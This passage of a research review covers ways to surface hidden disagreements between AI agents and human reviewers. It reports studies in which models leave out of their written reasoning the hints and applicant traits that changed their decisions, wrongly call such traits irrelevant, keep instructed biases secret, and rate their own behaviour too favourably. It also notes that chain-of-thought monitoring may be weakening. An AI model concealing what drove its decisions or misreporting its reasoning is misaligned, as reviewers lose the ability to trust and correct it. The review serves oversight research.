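The Torch misunderstanding is about a definition, but most of the others do not come from an ambiguous word. When GPT-5.4 first picked the four most ambiguous expressions in a conversation and then asked only about those, its F1 fell to 9.7%. The meanings it listed for a term were often so general that both participants' interpretations fell under the same option.

The shares for real meetings are based only on what three models found, which may not be typical of everything the participants left unsaid. In the synthetic conversations, the trained model caught 65% of criterial disagreements but only 37% of referential ones, so referential disagreements may be more common in real meetings than the table shows.

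The synthetic tests also provide little evidence about implicit weights, because GPT-5.4 was instructed not to invent participants who differed only in how important they considered something. Multiple-choice questions might work less well for weights, since two people who weigh data quality very differently could both choose "very important".

### Questions between AI agents

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on teams of AI agents in two tests. In the first, two copies of a model discussed how to solve each of 148 difficult programming tasks from a collection called BigCodeBench, and one of them then wrote the program. The second was HiddenBench, introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). It has 65 decision tasks in which each agent has only part of the information, so the agents have to pool what they know.

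After their discussion, the agents separately answered questions from the trained model. If their answers differed, each had to name the assumption behind its choice and respond to the other agents' choices. The table gives the share of tasks that each team solved with discussion alone and with discussion plus the questions.

| Agents | Programming | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.6% → 25.0% | 24.6% → 35.4% |
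| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.9% → 28.4% | 32.3% → 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% → 31.1% | 66.2% → 73.8% |

Each gain was between three and eleven tasks, so any one of them could be luck, but the questions helped in all six comparisons. Extra discussion does not seem to explain the gains. When the Qwen3-8B agents had to look for hidden disagreements themselves, they talked for more than seven extra rounds per HiddenBench task and solved only one more task than before. With the trained model's questions, they needed fewer than two extra rounds and solved seven more.

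HiddenBench mainly tests whether agents share facts that only one of them has. The programming test comes closer to exposing tacit premises, but the questions cannot reveal a mistaken assumption that both copies of the model make.

### Applying the method to an AI system and its reviewer

In these experiments, Liu and colleagues compared people with people and AI agents with AI agents, but they did not test the method on an AI system and a human reviewer.

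In the dropped-rows case, the agent and reviewer already know that they disagree about the change, but not about which premise. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used tells the model to avoid topics that the participants openly debated. For this case, it would have to look for facts that both sides accept but may interpret differently, such as the loss of 2% of the rows. A useful question might be "Which rows did you expect the change to drop?", with these options:

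- A. Damaged entries from all the hospitals in similar proportions
- B. Mostly entries from one or two hospitals
- C. Mostly old entries that no current study uses
- D. I had not considered where they came from

The agent would probably choose A and the reviewer B, and they could then count the rows. But the model could write this question only if someone had mentioned that the data come from several hospitals, or if it had the project's documentation or a sample of the data. The agent should not write the questions itself, because it is unlikely to ask about something it takes for granted.

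For programming tasks, a model can also look for questions by considering how different answers would change the program. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that tries to find such questions and filter out unnecessary ones before a coding agent builds on its own interpretation of a request. The system found more of the necessary questions than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands with the same underlying model. An older system, ClarifyGPT, compares the behavior of several programs written for the same request, but asks many unnecessary questions.

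Option D matters because an agent may have had no view. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to choose between values such as truthfulness and privacy, then compared the resulting rankings with rankings based on how the models acted in dilemmas. The rankings matched better when the models could answer "equal" or "depends" about the values and the researchers excluded those answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings. When the models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A reviewer might therefore let an agent answer that it had no view, but still make it decide what to do with the rows.

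Even if the agent chooses A, the reviewer needs a reason to believe that answer. The simulated participants' instructions stated their assumptions, so their answers were bound to reflect them. An agent might instead choose whichever assumption sounds reasonable for an AI system to make.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models on predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Reading the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but the models did just as well when they predicted the behaviour of capable AI agents in general (0.28). They also tended to describe themselves too favourably.

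Predicting behaviour across many situations is probably harder than reporting an assumption from a task just completed, so this result doesn't mean the agent's answer would be wrong. But it does give the reviewer a reason to ask another model, which has seen only the task, what an AI agent would probably have assumed. If that model also chooses A, the agent's answer may be no more than a good guess about AI agents.

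For some assumptions, the agent's program is better evidence than what the agent says. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines an implicit assumption in AI-written code as a statement that meets three conditions: the prompt doesn't contain it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the program behave differently. For example, a program that deletes every row with an unfamiliar date format treats those rows as worthless, when it could convert the dates instead. The reviewer can check for this assumption by running the program on valid records with unusual dates.

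The belief that the lost rows are spread evenly is harder to find in the code, because a program that deletes unreadable rows works the same way whatever its author believed about where the rows came from. The reviewer would have to test the belief as a crux, by telling fresh copies of the agent that most of the rows came from one hospital and checking whether they still delete them.

The questions can interfere with such tests. An agent that has just read option B might check the hospitals for the first time, and its later work would no longer show what it had assumed. *SWE-Clar* (2026) avoids a similar problem when testing coding agents. An agent first asks a simulated client about incomplete requirements. The test then continues from that conversation in two separate branches. In one, the agent answers questions about the requirements, and in the other, it builds the software without seeing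 those questions. A reviewer could likewise question one copy of the data-cleaning agent and let another finish the work.

The agent's written reasoning may also help. When GPT-5.4 could read the participants' private thoughts at each turn of the synthetic conversations, its F1 rose from 49.5% to 74.1%. But those thoughts were written under instructions to include detail about what each person meant, and a real agent may leave its premises out of its reasoning.

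### Questioning the reviewer

A reviewer who only feels that the change looks wrong may not recognize their objection in any of the options, but a conversation can help them find it first. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) tested Socratic questioning with data annotators, who label examples for training AI systems and often disagree about the labels. In Socratic questioning, the questioner asks someone to explain and examine a claim instead of arguing for another one.

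Each of 133 annotators labelled two items. One was an Amazon review that might be sarcastic, and the other was a sentence that might express where someone had lived or died. One such sentence said that Litvinenko died of poisoning "in his home in London", and the annotator had to decide whether it expressed that he lived there. The annotators then discussed both labels with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and labelled the items again. The model was told to ask for reasons and point out inconsistencies without using outside knowledge.

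Some of its questions tested where an annotator drew the line between two labels. One annotator considered a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model asked whether the title "Didn't Like This At All" would have changed this view, and the annotator said it would, so the label depended on the wordplay as well as the negative opinion. Similarly, a questioner could ask the reviewer of the data-cleaning change whether they would still object if the program saved the dropped rows in a separate file. If not, they may be more worried about losing the rows permanently than about leaving them out of one study.

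Khadar and colleagues compared their results with a 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which annotators discussed the same items with each other. For the sentences about where people lived or died, annotators changed 23.9% of their labels after talking to the model, compared with 7.6% in the earlier experiment. On the sentences with an official answer, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, compared with a rise from 47.2% to 48.9% in the earlier experiment. The two experiments did not differ significantly in how often annotators changed their labels for sarcasm.

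The comparison favours the model because the earlier figures include some labels that nobody discussed. Accuracy rose by only eight labels out of 71, and the whole gain came from annotators switching to "not expressed". Khadar and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrongly told people that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly, which would push them towards that answer. They report that it corrected misunderstandings of the task more often than it caused them. But no group labelled the items twice without the model, so it is unclear how much the questioning itself helped.

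Annotators also became more confident. They were very sure of 57.5% of their labels before the conversation and 85.3% after it. This may not be a good sign, because the chatbot's most common type of message approved the annotator's label. One annotator felt more confident because the chatbot had understood their distinction. A reviewer could likewise become more confident in a verdict without examining the premise behind it.

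The main difficulty Liu and colleagues found is that the transcript doesn't contain people's private background. Interviewing the reviewer first could reduce this problem. If the reviewer mentioned a hospital with an odd date format, a model could turn this into a neutral question for the agent that also includes other plausible options. The interviewer would have to avoid giving its own opinion. Claude 3 Haiku told one annotator which label it thought was more accurate, and another annotator felt that one could "steam roll the AI".

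Reviewers also need to feel safe answering honestly. Liu and colleagues advise against using their questions to monitor people or judge their performance, and recommend that every participant give consent and see the results. If an employer used the answers to assess its reviewers, they might choose whichever option sounded most careful instead of the one that matched what they had assumed.

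## Judges who apply the same criteria with different weights

Psychologists have long used people's verdicts to work out their implicit weights, which multiple-choice questions can easily miss. They collect a person's verdicts on many cases, describe each case by the same few features, and look for the weights that best reproduce the verdicts.

### Weights fitted to human judgments

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond pioneered this approach in the 1950s. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an early study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the patients' answers about what they saw in inkblots. For each clinician, Hammond fitted a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a patient's answers by a weight and adds up the results. Models fitted to 39 of the patients predicted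 the clinicians' estimates for the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85. The weights showed that some clinicians relied on features unrelated to intelligence and others neglected useful ones.

In a later study, 81 British judges each made bail decisions on 41 invented cases that varied in nine features, such as the seriousness of the offence. Seven cases were duplicates, included to test whether each judge decided consistently. The judges then ranked the features by importance, so the researchers could compare the rankings with their decisions. Models from studies of this kind contain about three features on average, even when people had more information.

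Hammond's clinicians could not accurately state their own weights. In later experiments, people were much better at picking out their own weights from several sets. A reviewer who can't say how much weight they give to data quality might therefore still recognize the right figure in a list.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that the older studies probably misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone adds up weighted features. They asked people to make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, and then to report the weight they gave each feature. Only 40% chose as if adding up weighted features, and the rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on one feature alone. Once they allowed for this, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted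 to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes and 0.57 for films. People also knew their own weights better than strangers who had seen all their choices. But these participants were choosing what they liked and reported their weights straight afterwards, which may be easier than explaining a professional judgment built on years of cases.

Language models seem to have only partial knowledge of this kind. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the attribute a model named as the main reason for its choice matched the one inferred from its choices 61% of the time. The figure ranged from 56% for choices about software to 70% for those about policy.

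### Disagreement from inconsistency

Two people with the same weights can still disagree if they apply them inconsistently. An equation that Hammond and his colleagues developed shows how much this matters. Let G be the correlation between the verdicts that two reviewers' fitted models predict, and let R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each reviewer's actual verdicts follow their own model. If the models capture everything the reviewers have in common, the correlation between their verdicts is

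r = G × R₁ × R₂

Suppose two reviewers have identical weights, so G is 1, but each follows them only loosely, with R₁ and R₂ at 0.8. Their verdicts then correlate at 0.64. Two perfectly consistent reviewers whose models correlate at only 0.8 would agree more closely, because their verdicts would also correlate at 0.8.

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied pairs of people who weighted the same criteria differently and did not know it. For each problem, they answered separately, discussed it until they agreed on an answer, privately reconsidered, and then learned the correct answer. Their weights became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because they applied the new weights less consistently. In Brehmer's 1976 review of such experiments, inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than differences in weights did.

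A reviewer who disagrees with an agent should therefore check for inconsistency before looking for a hidden weight. If the reviewer rejects the data-cleaning change on Monday and approves an identical one on Thursday, no set of weights will explain both verdicts. Hammond and Brehmer also built a computer program that let people compare their weights, change them and see how the changes affected their disagreement. This feedback helped people resolve conflicts faster.

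### The same attribute scores and different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted weights to 21 language models acting as judges. The models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, each pair written in response to one request. Each model chose the better answer overall and, in separate questions, judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or warmth. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded a comparison if the model's choice changed.

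They then fitted this formula to each judge's verdicts:

Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is an attribute's weight, and b allows for a general leaning towards A or B. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%.

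One pair of answers gave advice on home workouts. All 19 judges in the main analysis found B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found A more insightful. Yet eight preferred A and eleven preferred B. Different weights can produce such a split. Suppose that only these two attributes matter and that b is zero. If a judge gives specificity a weight of 1.5 and insight a weight of 0.5, the total is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so the judge prefers A with a probability of 27%. A judge with the two weights reversed gets a total of +1 and prefers A with a probability of 73%.

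Each judge's fitted weights were stable. Cao and colleagues fitted them separately to two halves of the data, and the corrected correlation between the two sets (the reliability) was between 0.91 and 0.99. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Noise in the fitting cannot explain this gap, because simulated judges with identical true weights had an average correlation of 0.94.

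Judges could also get different weights because they score the attributes differently. To rule this out, the researchers gave every judge the same scores, taken from the majority view on each attribute, and fitted the weights again. The average correlation was 0.58, and the formula predicted the judges' verdicts almost as well as before. For example, one Gemma model gave instruction-following more weight than correctness, while an older one gave empathy more weight than correctness.

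Cao and colleagues also claim a "hidden consensus" about attributes, since two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the figure covers only the 22% of comparisons on which both judges were consistent. When the researchers used a single reading of each attribute, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners. Agreement was also low on some attributes that counted heavily. Judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Some of their disagreements must therefore have been about whether an answer was correct.

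The best evidence that judges weight criteria differently comes from cases in which two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none. They still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Some of these disagreements may reflect inconsistent judging rather than different weights, because each judge chose an overall winner only once and saw the answers in only one order.

Seven people also judged 23 of the pairs. On the 21 pairs that had divided the models, they agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. But the researchers had chosen pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. They report no fitted weights for these people, and 23 verdicts per person would be far too few to estimate 87 weights. The study therefore does not show how an AI judge's weights differ from a human reviewer's.

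### Replacing a judge's weights

If a judge scores attributes well but weights them badly for some purpose, its weights can be replaced without retraining the model. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute scores and fitted new weights to the preferred answers in each of 17 datasets. People chose the preferred answers in some datasets, and AI systems or benchmark rules chose them in others. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement with these preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

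With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning (further training of the model itself) for all four models tested with both methods. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, perhaps because reweighting applies the same weights to every request.

The researchers also tried telling the judges which six attributes mattered most. This improved accuracy, but for three of the four models it helped less than reweighting the same six attributes. For the fourth, the two methods helped about equally. The instructions raised the smallest model's accuracy but moved its fitted weights further from the target. A reviewer who tells an agent to give data quality more weight should therefore check its later verdicts to see whether the weight has changed.

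New weights can be no better than the verdicts they are based on. Choosing the longer answer matched the preferred answer 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another, so someone still has to decide whose preferences the judge should follow.

### Different readings of the same rules

These differences remain even when every judge has the same written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's published model spec, which describes how its models should behave. Each model judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with the spec.

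Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Claude and o3 agreed 67.5% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini 76.8%. Claude and o3 would have agreed about 51% of the time if they had flagged responses independently at these rates. Fleiss' kappa across all three models was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The requests forced a choice between competing values, so the models would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations.

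Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules and give three examples:

- A parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided one. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements. Claude held that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual.
- A user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the response gave a simplified educational example. Claude accepted it, but o3 considered it financial advice that needed a disclaimer.
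- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the response declined. Gemini thought the spec allowed the model to push back in the user's interest. Claude thought that the user was entitled to have their own material rewritten.

The first two disagreements come from tacit premises about what "factual" and "advice" cover, so a clearer definition could settle them. The third is closer to a difference in weights, because both considerations apply and the rules would have to specify which takes priority.

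The curriculum case may also help explain why the judges in the study by Cao and colleagues agreed so little about factual accuracy. If one judge counts omissions and another doesn't, their scores will differ even when they accept the same facts. Giving both judges the majority's scores makes their weights easier to compare but hides this disagreement.

### Matching verdicts with different reasons

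Two judges with different weights can also agree for a long time. Suppose faster versions of the data-cleaning software usually lose fewer rows. An agent that cares mostly about speed and a reviewer who cares mostly about missing patients will approve the same versions until one is faster but loses more rows. Researchers in Hammond's tradition call this false agreement.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found a similar pattern when native speakers and an AI inspector, Claude Sonnet 5, checked 179 solutions to mathematics problems in eleven languages. They agreed almost perfectly about which answers were correct (a kappa of 0.93). But their agreement was barely better than chance (0.09) when they judged whether a solution with a wrong answer had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

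Most of the gap arose because the people had received a narrower definition of this failure and a different example in their instructions. When Beesetty gave the inspector the same instructions as the people, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on cases with clear labels. The two groups of people agreed with each other at 0.66. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges can reach the same verdicts while using different definitions, but not that the model and the people reasoned in fundamentally different ways.

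Asking for a single reason can create further differences. Half of the failures in Beesetty's larger collection fitted more than one category, and the program assigned each to the first category that matched. The share assigned to the category for solutions that dropped or misused a key detail ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the program tested the categories.

### Limits of fitted weights

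Fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, not the process that produced it. Hammond and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to the statistical procedure, but Hammond later regretted emphasising that procedure so much. Other researchers have reproduced people's verdicts with simple rules that may depend on only one feature. For instance, a reviewer who rejects every change that loses more than 1% of the rows might seem to give lost rows a large weight, but no gain in speed would persuade them to accept such a change.

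The weights also depend on which attributes the researchers chose, since a factor outside the list gets no weight of its own. Overlapping attributes can also make the weights hard to interpret. The list of 87 includes verbosity, elaboration and level of detail, and a judge's preference for long answers could be split among them.

A premise can also be mistaken for a weight. In the data-cleaning case, one reviewer might put the chance of a skewed dataset at 10% and consider it fifty times as bad as the extra speed is good. Another might put the chance at 50% and consider the harm ten times as bad. For both, the expected harm is five times the benefit (0.1 × 50 = 0.5 × 10 = 5), so a model fitted to their verdicts could give lost rows the same weight for each. Counting the rows by hospital might change the second reviewer's verdict without changing how bad the first reviewer considers the harm.

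Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman dealt with this problem in a dispute about police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s. The police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, while opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet does with what it ought to do. Hammond and Adelman learned from the policy makers which effects mattered, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on its stopping power, the injuries it caused and its danger to bystanders. They gave the three ratings equal weight and recommended a bullet that the police and the city council accepted.

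Somebody could have disputed the equal weights. But the recommended bullet was better than the old one on all three criteria, so people with very different weights could prefer it. If the data-cleaning change is faster but worse for a small hospital's patients, whether someone prefers it will depend on their weights.

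## Factors that change a verdict but go unmentioned

A judge's fitted weights cover only the attributes that researchers chose to include. A reviewer might read the AI system's written reasoning to find factors nobody thought of, but that reasoning often leaves out whatever drove the verdict.

Most tests for unmentioned factors use hints. The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added remark, such as that an expert thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the remark probably influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would include the remark.

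### How often models mention a hint that changed their answer

The problem is older than today's reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers ordered the answer options to favour one of them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option but never gave the order as a reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

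*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer model from the developer of DeepSeek-R1, had the highest rate, so low rates are not inevitable in reasoning models.

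Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). An agent that has approved one version of a change might therefore be unlikely to say that the earlier approval affected its view of the next version.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Scoring is difficult partly because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore separates reasoning that only mentions the hint from reasoning that uses it, for instance to break a tie.

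Young also searched for keywords and found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

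Reasoning that omits a hint can still look complete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint "the answer is 4". An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Hint tests may exaggerate the problem, because a model doesn't need to reason in writing to copy an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more accurate when the model needs it to do the task. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but that this may be fragile. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that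 make such monitoring possible are weakening.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach a decision. For example, a model may need to write out a loan applicant's finances to reach a decision, and still base that decision partly on something it never writes down.

### Searching for factors nobody planted

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, describe an automated search for such factors. They tested seven models from 2025 on whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 inputs), approve a loan (2,500) or admit a student to university (1,500). They use "bias" for any factor that systematically shifts decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The search works as follows:

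1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 and proposes factors that might affect a decision, with instructions for adding each factor to an application or removing it. It sees none of the tested model's answers.
2. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of them, the program drops that factor.
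3. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without it. A separate model checks whether they differ in any other way. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.
4. The tested model decides on both versions. Where the decisions differ, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor. The program again drops factors cited more than 30% of the time.
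5. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the differing decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 1,490 loan applications that gave the applicant's ethnicity as either majority or minority. It approved the minority versions 6.0 percentage points more often. This effect and its p-value (2.7 × 10⁻¹³) imply that the two versions received different decisions for about 150 applications. Claude approved only the minority version in about 120 of these and only the majority version in about 30:

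- Effect: (120 − 30) / 1,490 = 6.0%
- McNemar's statistic: (120 − 30) / √(120 + 30) ≈ 7.3

If ethnicity made no difference, the split would be about 75 to 75 and the statistic would usually lie between −2 and 2. The reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications printed by Arcuschin and colleagues, a 55-year-old janitor who reports an income of $156,564 wants to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

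The pair shows how a model can use the same facts to support either verdict, but it is weak evidence that ethnicity changed this particular decision. Claude decided only once on each version, and some decisions would change between runs anyway. About 30 decisions changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that perhaps a similar number of the 120 were also due to chance. The evidence for an effect of ethnicity is the imbalance across all the pairs.

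Testing many factors would produce some false alarms, so the program divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of factors it tests. With 100 factors, a result needs a p-value below 0.0005, or a statistic of about 3.5. To save computing, the program starts with 20 applications from each group and doubles the sample at each stage. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence is very strong or if the factor has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The threshold is stricter at the early stages because checking the results repeatedly would otherwise produce more false alarms.

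The table lists the factors that changed decisions but mostly went unmentioned. Where several tests covered the same factor, it gives the range of their effects.

| Task | Factor that raised approval | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female applicant | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Name or other cue suggesting a Black applicant | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
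| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The consistent direction for sex and ethnicity is unlikely to be due to chance, even though a third of the published 95% confidence intervals include zero. Those intervals are less sensitive than McNemar's test because their formula treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants, whereas the test uses the fact that each pair describes the same person.

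The effect sizes are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. The strict tests probably did cause the search to miss some factors, but keeping only the strongest results tends to exaggerate the size of the effects that remain.

In a separate check, the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and either to mention this in its reasoning or to keep it secret. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly dropped all 40 that the model mentioned.

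"Unmentioned" here means rarely mentioned. In the printed example about Spanish, the applicant's bilingualism appears in the model's reasoning as a reason to approve her, but the skill appeared in only 11.8% of the cases where the decision changed. In the résumé study by Macar and colleagues, language skills often had the opposite effect, so a factor that helps an applicant with one system may hurt her with another.

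A more serious gap is that the search misses factors that a model's output dismisses as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it described them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The rules count this as mentioning the factor, so the program drops the factor even if it affected the decision. A false denial is worse for reviewers than silence because it may persuade them that there is nothing to check. The denials would need a separate test, which could use the same pairs of applications.

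The search also can't test a factor that o3 doesn't propose. In the data-cleaning case, o3 might suggest the size of the change, the number of tests or the tone of the author's message. It would suggest the hospital's date format only if that format was visible in the 30 examples. A reviewer who suspects another factor can add it to the list.

If the tone of the message turned out to affect the verdict, the reason could be a weight on tone itself or a premise, such as that careful writers test their code more thoroughly. To find out which, the reviewer could state in both versions exactly how much testing the author did. If tone then stopped affecting the verdict, the premise would be the more likely explanation.

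### When a model silently sides with one document

Sometimes the missing information is that the evidence was contradictory. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small language models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document said that Ireland gained independence in 1922 and the other said 1985.

The main model tested was a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. Without an instruction to report disagreements between the documents, it pointed out the conflict in 10.9% of 1,443 answers. With an instruction to report any conflict, it did so in 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In 22.4% of those 1,500, it reported the conflict without choosing a side, and in 12.9% it reported the conflict but still favoured one document. Another 47.1% were plain one-sided answers, and the rest were mostly incomplete.

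Assefa and Cho then looked at the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They averaged this activity separately over answers that used the first document and answers that used the second. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and how far new activity lies along it indicates which document the model is using. The method scored 0.994 at separating the two kinds of answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

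This is less useful to a reviewer than it sounds, because the signal was strongest while the model was writing its answer, when anyone who has read the documents can already see which one it is following. Steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activity as it works, was more informative. Steering one way raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction made almost no difference. The original direction therefore influences the choice and doesn't merely reflect it.

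Reporting the conflict appears to depend on different activity, strongest in a later layer just before the answer begins. Assefa and Cho tested this on 109 cases in which the model had not followed the instruction to report the conflict and seemed unable to answer correctly without the documents. Steering along one direction made it report the conflict in up to 29 cases. Adding a second direction, meant to stop it from settling on one side, raised this to 46 (42%), including 27 in which it declined to choose. It still gave a one-sided answer in 56 of the 109 cases.

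In one of these cases, the documents gave conflicting dates for the first Pokémon game, 1996 and 1989. The model had answered 1989, but with steering it output both dates and a statement that the correct one could not be determined from the documents.

All 109 cases contained a real conflict, so the result doesn't show whether a steered model would also report conflicts that don't exist. Running the same steering on documents that agree would test this. Much larger models may behave differently.

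Steering got the model to report that the documents conflicted, but not to explain why it had preferred one of them. Knowing about a conflict could still help a reviewer find a crux. Suppose one page of the hospital project's documentation says that unfamiliar dates mean damaged rows, and another says that one hospital uses its own date format. If the agent reported this conflict before deleting the rows, the reviewer would know what to check.

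### Follow-up questions about an explanation

A reviewer who can't see the model's internal activity can still question its explanation. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that writes the questions automatically. It does a similar job to cross-examination between debaters but doesn't need an opponent.

The program breaks the original question and the model's explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb or other link, and an object. It then looks for patterns, such as a statement in the explanation whose subject is the object of a statement in the question. A language model turns the best patterns into yes-or-no questions, and the program works out which answers are consistent with the explanation. Any other answer counts as a contradiction.

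In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The explanation from Flan-UL2, the model being tested, was that the first guest was giving items, but its answer was the second guest. The follow-up question was whether donating items implied that the first guest was giving. The consistent answer is yes, which conflicts with the model's choice.

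Some earlier methods test a model by changing the original question, for instance by adding adjectives or swapping the people's backgrounds. Those changes are easy to control, but they can't be used to test a new claim in the explanation. Chen and colleagues (2023) used a more flexible method, in which a language model writes follow-up questions. Villa and colleagues compared their program with this method on 20 explanations. Three people rated each question, giving top marks if it could expose a contradiction and came with the right expected answer.

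The best version of Cross-Examiner got top marks for 45.0% of its questions, compared with 38.3% for the best version of the simpler method. But Cross-Examiner was meant to write two questions per explanation and the simpler method three, so the simpler method produced more good questions in total, about 23 out of 60 compared with about 18 out of 40.

Cross-Examiner's advantage over the simpler method is that it produced fewer bad questions. It failed to write a question 30% of the time, but a program can detect most of these failures. Excluding the detectable failures, about 64% of its questions were good, compared with 41% for the simpler method. Even this difference is uncertain, because the test used only 20 explanations from one old model. The ratings also measure the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed.

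The expected answers can be wrong. In the charity example, Cross-Examiner's expected answer was "yes" to whether this guest's donation implied giving, but "no" to whether donating items is giving. A model that sensibly answered yes to both would appear to contradict its explanation.

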